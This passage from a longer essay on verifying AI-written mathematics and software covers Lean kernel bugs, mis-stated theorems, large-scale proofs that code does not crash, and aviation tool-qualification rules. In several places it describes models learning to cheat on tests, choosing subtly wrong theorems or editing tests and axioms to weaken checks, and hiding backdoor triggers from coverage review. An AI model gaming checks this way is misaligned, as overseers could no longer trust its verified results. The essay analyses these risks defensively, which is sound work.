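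*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the two kernels had unrelated bugs and the proof exploited both. The official kernel had omitted a check. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, an error its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the official kernel's bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. Running lean4lean alongside the official kernel would have given no protection against this common-mode failure.

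Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post written that week, compares the second checker to a spare car that is towed everywhere and breaks down along with the first. Its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had passed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, although the errors were found through a deliberate search and not through a false proof that someone had believed.

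Software around the kernel can also fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text. The bug let a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear in the editor with the blue marks that normally mean "checked". It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since patched it.

By October, Lean came with five kernels, the programs that check proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent under close human supervision. Claude is untrusted, but the official kernel checked its proof, so a false proof would have had to exploit a bug in that kernel and get past the people supervising the work. A translation into Rust guards against faults in Lean's own compiler.

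The extra kernels cannot yet handle the largest projects. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. Checking a proof with a second kernel is therefore hardest when the proof is too long for a person to read.

### A bet on the next false proof

In 2026, two specialists in formal verification made a $256 bet about whether a flawed AI proof will get past the checks within a year. The pessimist wins only if such a proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem.

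The pessimist argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean problems, and that models trained to pass a test often learn to cheat. The optimist also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would notice. An exploit has to pass through the exported file, which cannot run code or hide what it contains, and experts can examine its contents in many ways. The object behind the false Collatz proof, for instance, causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code.

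The optimist's case seems strong for kernel bugs but is weaker for wrong theorems, which he admits he considered only lightly. A wrong theorem causes no error, and each of its definitions can look normal.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a pump delivers exactly the prescribed dose. She measures doses in whole units and writes the theorem as

prescribed − delivered = 0.

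Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. If the prescription is 4 units and the pump delivers 3, the difference is 1 and the theorem fails, as it should. But if the pump delivers 20 units, Lean calculates 4 − 20 = 0 and the theorem holds. Every kernel will therefore accept a proof of the theorem for a pump that delivers five times the prescribed dose. Comparator cannot detect the mistake because it is in the challenge file.

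Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same trick to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In his version, 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 up. The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator. The solution was correct for only one of the 999,998 even numbers he examined, the number 6.

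A simple calculation for the number 20 exposed the error, since 3 + 3 is not 20. The pump engineer could likewise test her theorem before anyone starts on a proof, using a few results that ought to fail, such as a delivery of 20 units when 4 were prescribed.

Readers of AI-written mathematics often have less evidence that a proof is correct. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before "checked in Lean" means much, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on these papers. Three of the papers without Lean code were dropped from the release because of a sign error.

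A correct formal theorem does not guarantee that the accompanying text is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it does not check the written argument. Similarly, when a model supplies a verified program, its explanation of how the program works could be wrong.

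Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that models can do much of the proving. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but the pump example supports it. They also describe a use of these methods that needs no finished specification. The head of Claude Code had a model formally describe one of Anthropic's software kits, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The fixes are useful even though the exercise doesn't show how many problems remain.

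### Proving that 123 libraries do not crash

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs kept most software developers from trying. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of C per person-year.

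Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into theorems about all inputs. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked Claude's proofs.

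EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. The work took a few weeks.

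The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read all of that, but this doesn't matter if the kernel is sound. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library. Where Claude changed the code first, the proof applies only to the repaired version.

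The comparison with seL4 shows how much faster proof-writing has become, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team proved that its code does what a detailed specification requires. For most of the 123 libraries, Claude proved only that certain test programs do not crash. A library that produces wrong results, such as an image with red and blue swapped or twice the correct drug dose, would still pass if it exits normally. Claude went further in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for its compression format.

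Most servers and laptops do not use RISC-V, and the same library compiled for another processor is a different program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs. A proof about the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler. A backdoor like Ken Thompson's, which existed only in machine code, would be part of the program that the proof describes.

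Attackers can still look for whatever the proof leaves out. In an overnight test of a compression library verified in Lean, Claude ran 16 bug-hunting programs in parallel and found two bugs, both in code the proofs did not cover.

### Aviation's rule for tools

Civil aviation has long had to decide when to trust software that writes or checks other software. Its main software standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tools. Under these rules, if a tool replaces or reduces a required step, the developer must either verify the tool's output or qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is reliable.

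DO-178C classifies software by the worst effect its failure could have. A failure of Level A software could cause a catastrophe, such as a plane crash. A failure at Level D would be a minor nuisance, and Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet. A tool's qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on the software's level and on what the tool does.

| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its use justifies cutting other steps | Tool could only miss an error |
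|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that writes Level A flight software would need to be qualified at TQL-1 if no one checked its output. Its developer would have to specify what the model must do, then verify the model about as thoroughly as the flight software itself. No one knows how to do this for a model with billions of parameters. The practical choice is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it writes, as developers already do with code written by people.

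That limits the savings. If writing code takes 15 per cent of a project's budget and a model does it for free, the project still costs 85 per cent as much as before. The large savings would come from having models do the verification, but the qualification rules would then apply to the models again.

The table sets lighter requirements for a tool that can only miss errors, which makes sense if the tool's failures are unrelated to the mistakes in the code. A model that reviews its own code, or code from a closely related model, does not meet that condition. A proof kernel comes much closer. DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. The kernel would then need qualification as a verification tool, but the model that writes the proofs would not, because the kernel checks its output.

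### Independence and test coverage

At Level A, DO-178C sets 71 objectives, and developers must meet 30 of them "with independence". For verification, this means that the verifier must be someone other than the author who can judge the work objectively. This separation is weaker than a clean room's, since the verifier may read the code, discuss it with the author and study every earlier version.

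Level A also demands a kind of test coverage known as MC/DC, for modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take a simplified rule for an airliner's thrust reversers: they may open if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the wheels are carrying weight or they are spinning. Four tests are enough:

| Lever pulled | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Reversers open |
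|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the lever, the first and third only in the weight, and the last two only in the spinning. Trying every combination would take eight tests here, and more than a million for a decision with 20 conditions. MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so 21 tests could be enough for 20 conditions.

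This takes a lot of work. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied MC/DC to a science satellite's control software in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*. It took about 40 per cent of their total testing time, but it found important errors that their functional tests had missed.

Coverage rules can expose a backdoor that random tests would miss. Developers must derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests run. No requirement includes the secret 64-bit number, so no test triggers the backdoor, and the coverage report shows that its instructions never ran. The developer must then explain or remove those instructions. An attacker could avoid this by hiding the trigger in a table of numbers, where it needs no instructions of its own, or by adding a matching requirement.

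The rules also cannot correct wrong requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, the flight-control software followed its designers' specification when it pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Regulators' recent work on AI has mostly concerned machine-learning systems that perform tasks in aviation, such as recognising a runway in a camera image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI for such systems in November 2025. Ordinary code written by a model fits more naturally under the existing standards, which require the same evidence whoever the author is.

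### When a check can replace isolation

If engineers can state everything that matters about a program, and a trusted checker can verify it for every input, they gain nothing by isolating the program's author. A proof that a pump never delivers more than 10 units is just as valid if the model that wrote the pump's software learned from a thousand faulty pumps. For such a property, engineers would do better to work on the theorem than to run a clean room.

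Many important properties cannot be expressed as theorems. The courts in Altai's case compared the finished programs, but copyright also depends partly on a program's history, so a proof that code works correctly does not show whether someone copied it. No one can yet state in Lean that ten thousand training examples will not give a student model its teacher's habits, or that a shortlist of three suppliers did not omit a better one. For these properties, developers still have to control where the material comes from and who has seen it.

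The check also needs some isolation. If the model that writes the proof also drafts the theorem, it can choose one that is easy to prove but slightly wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose. A model that can edit the tests or the permitted axioms can weaken the check in the same way. It is safer for people to write the theorem, try it on results that ought to fail, and store it where the model cannot change it, all before the model begins its proof. This isolation is much more limited than the separation between Phoenix's two teams, because it covers only about a page of requirements and the model can still read them.
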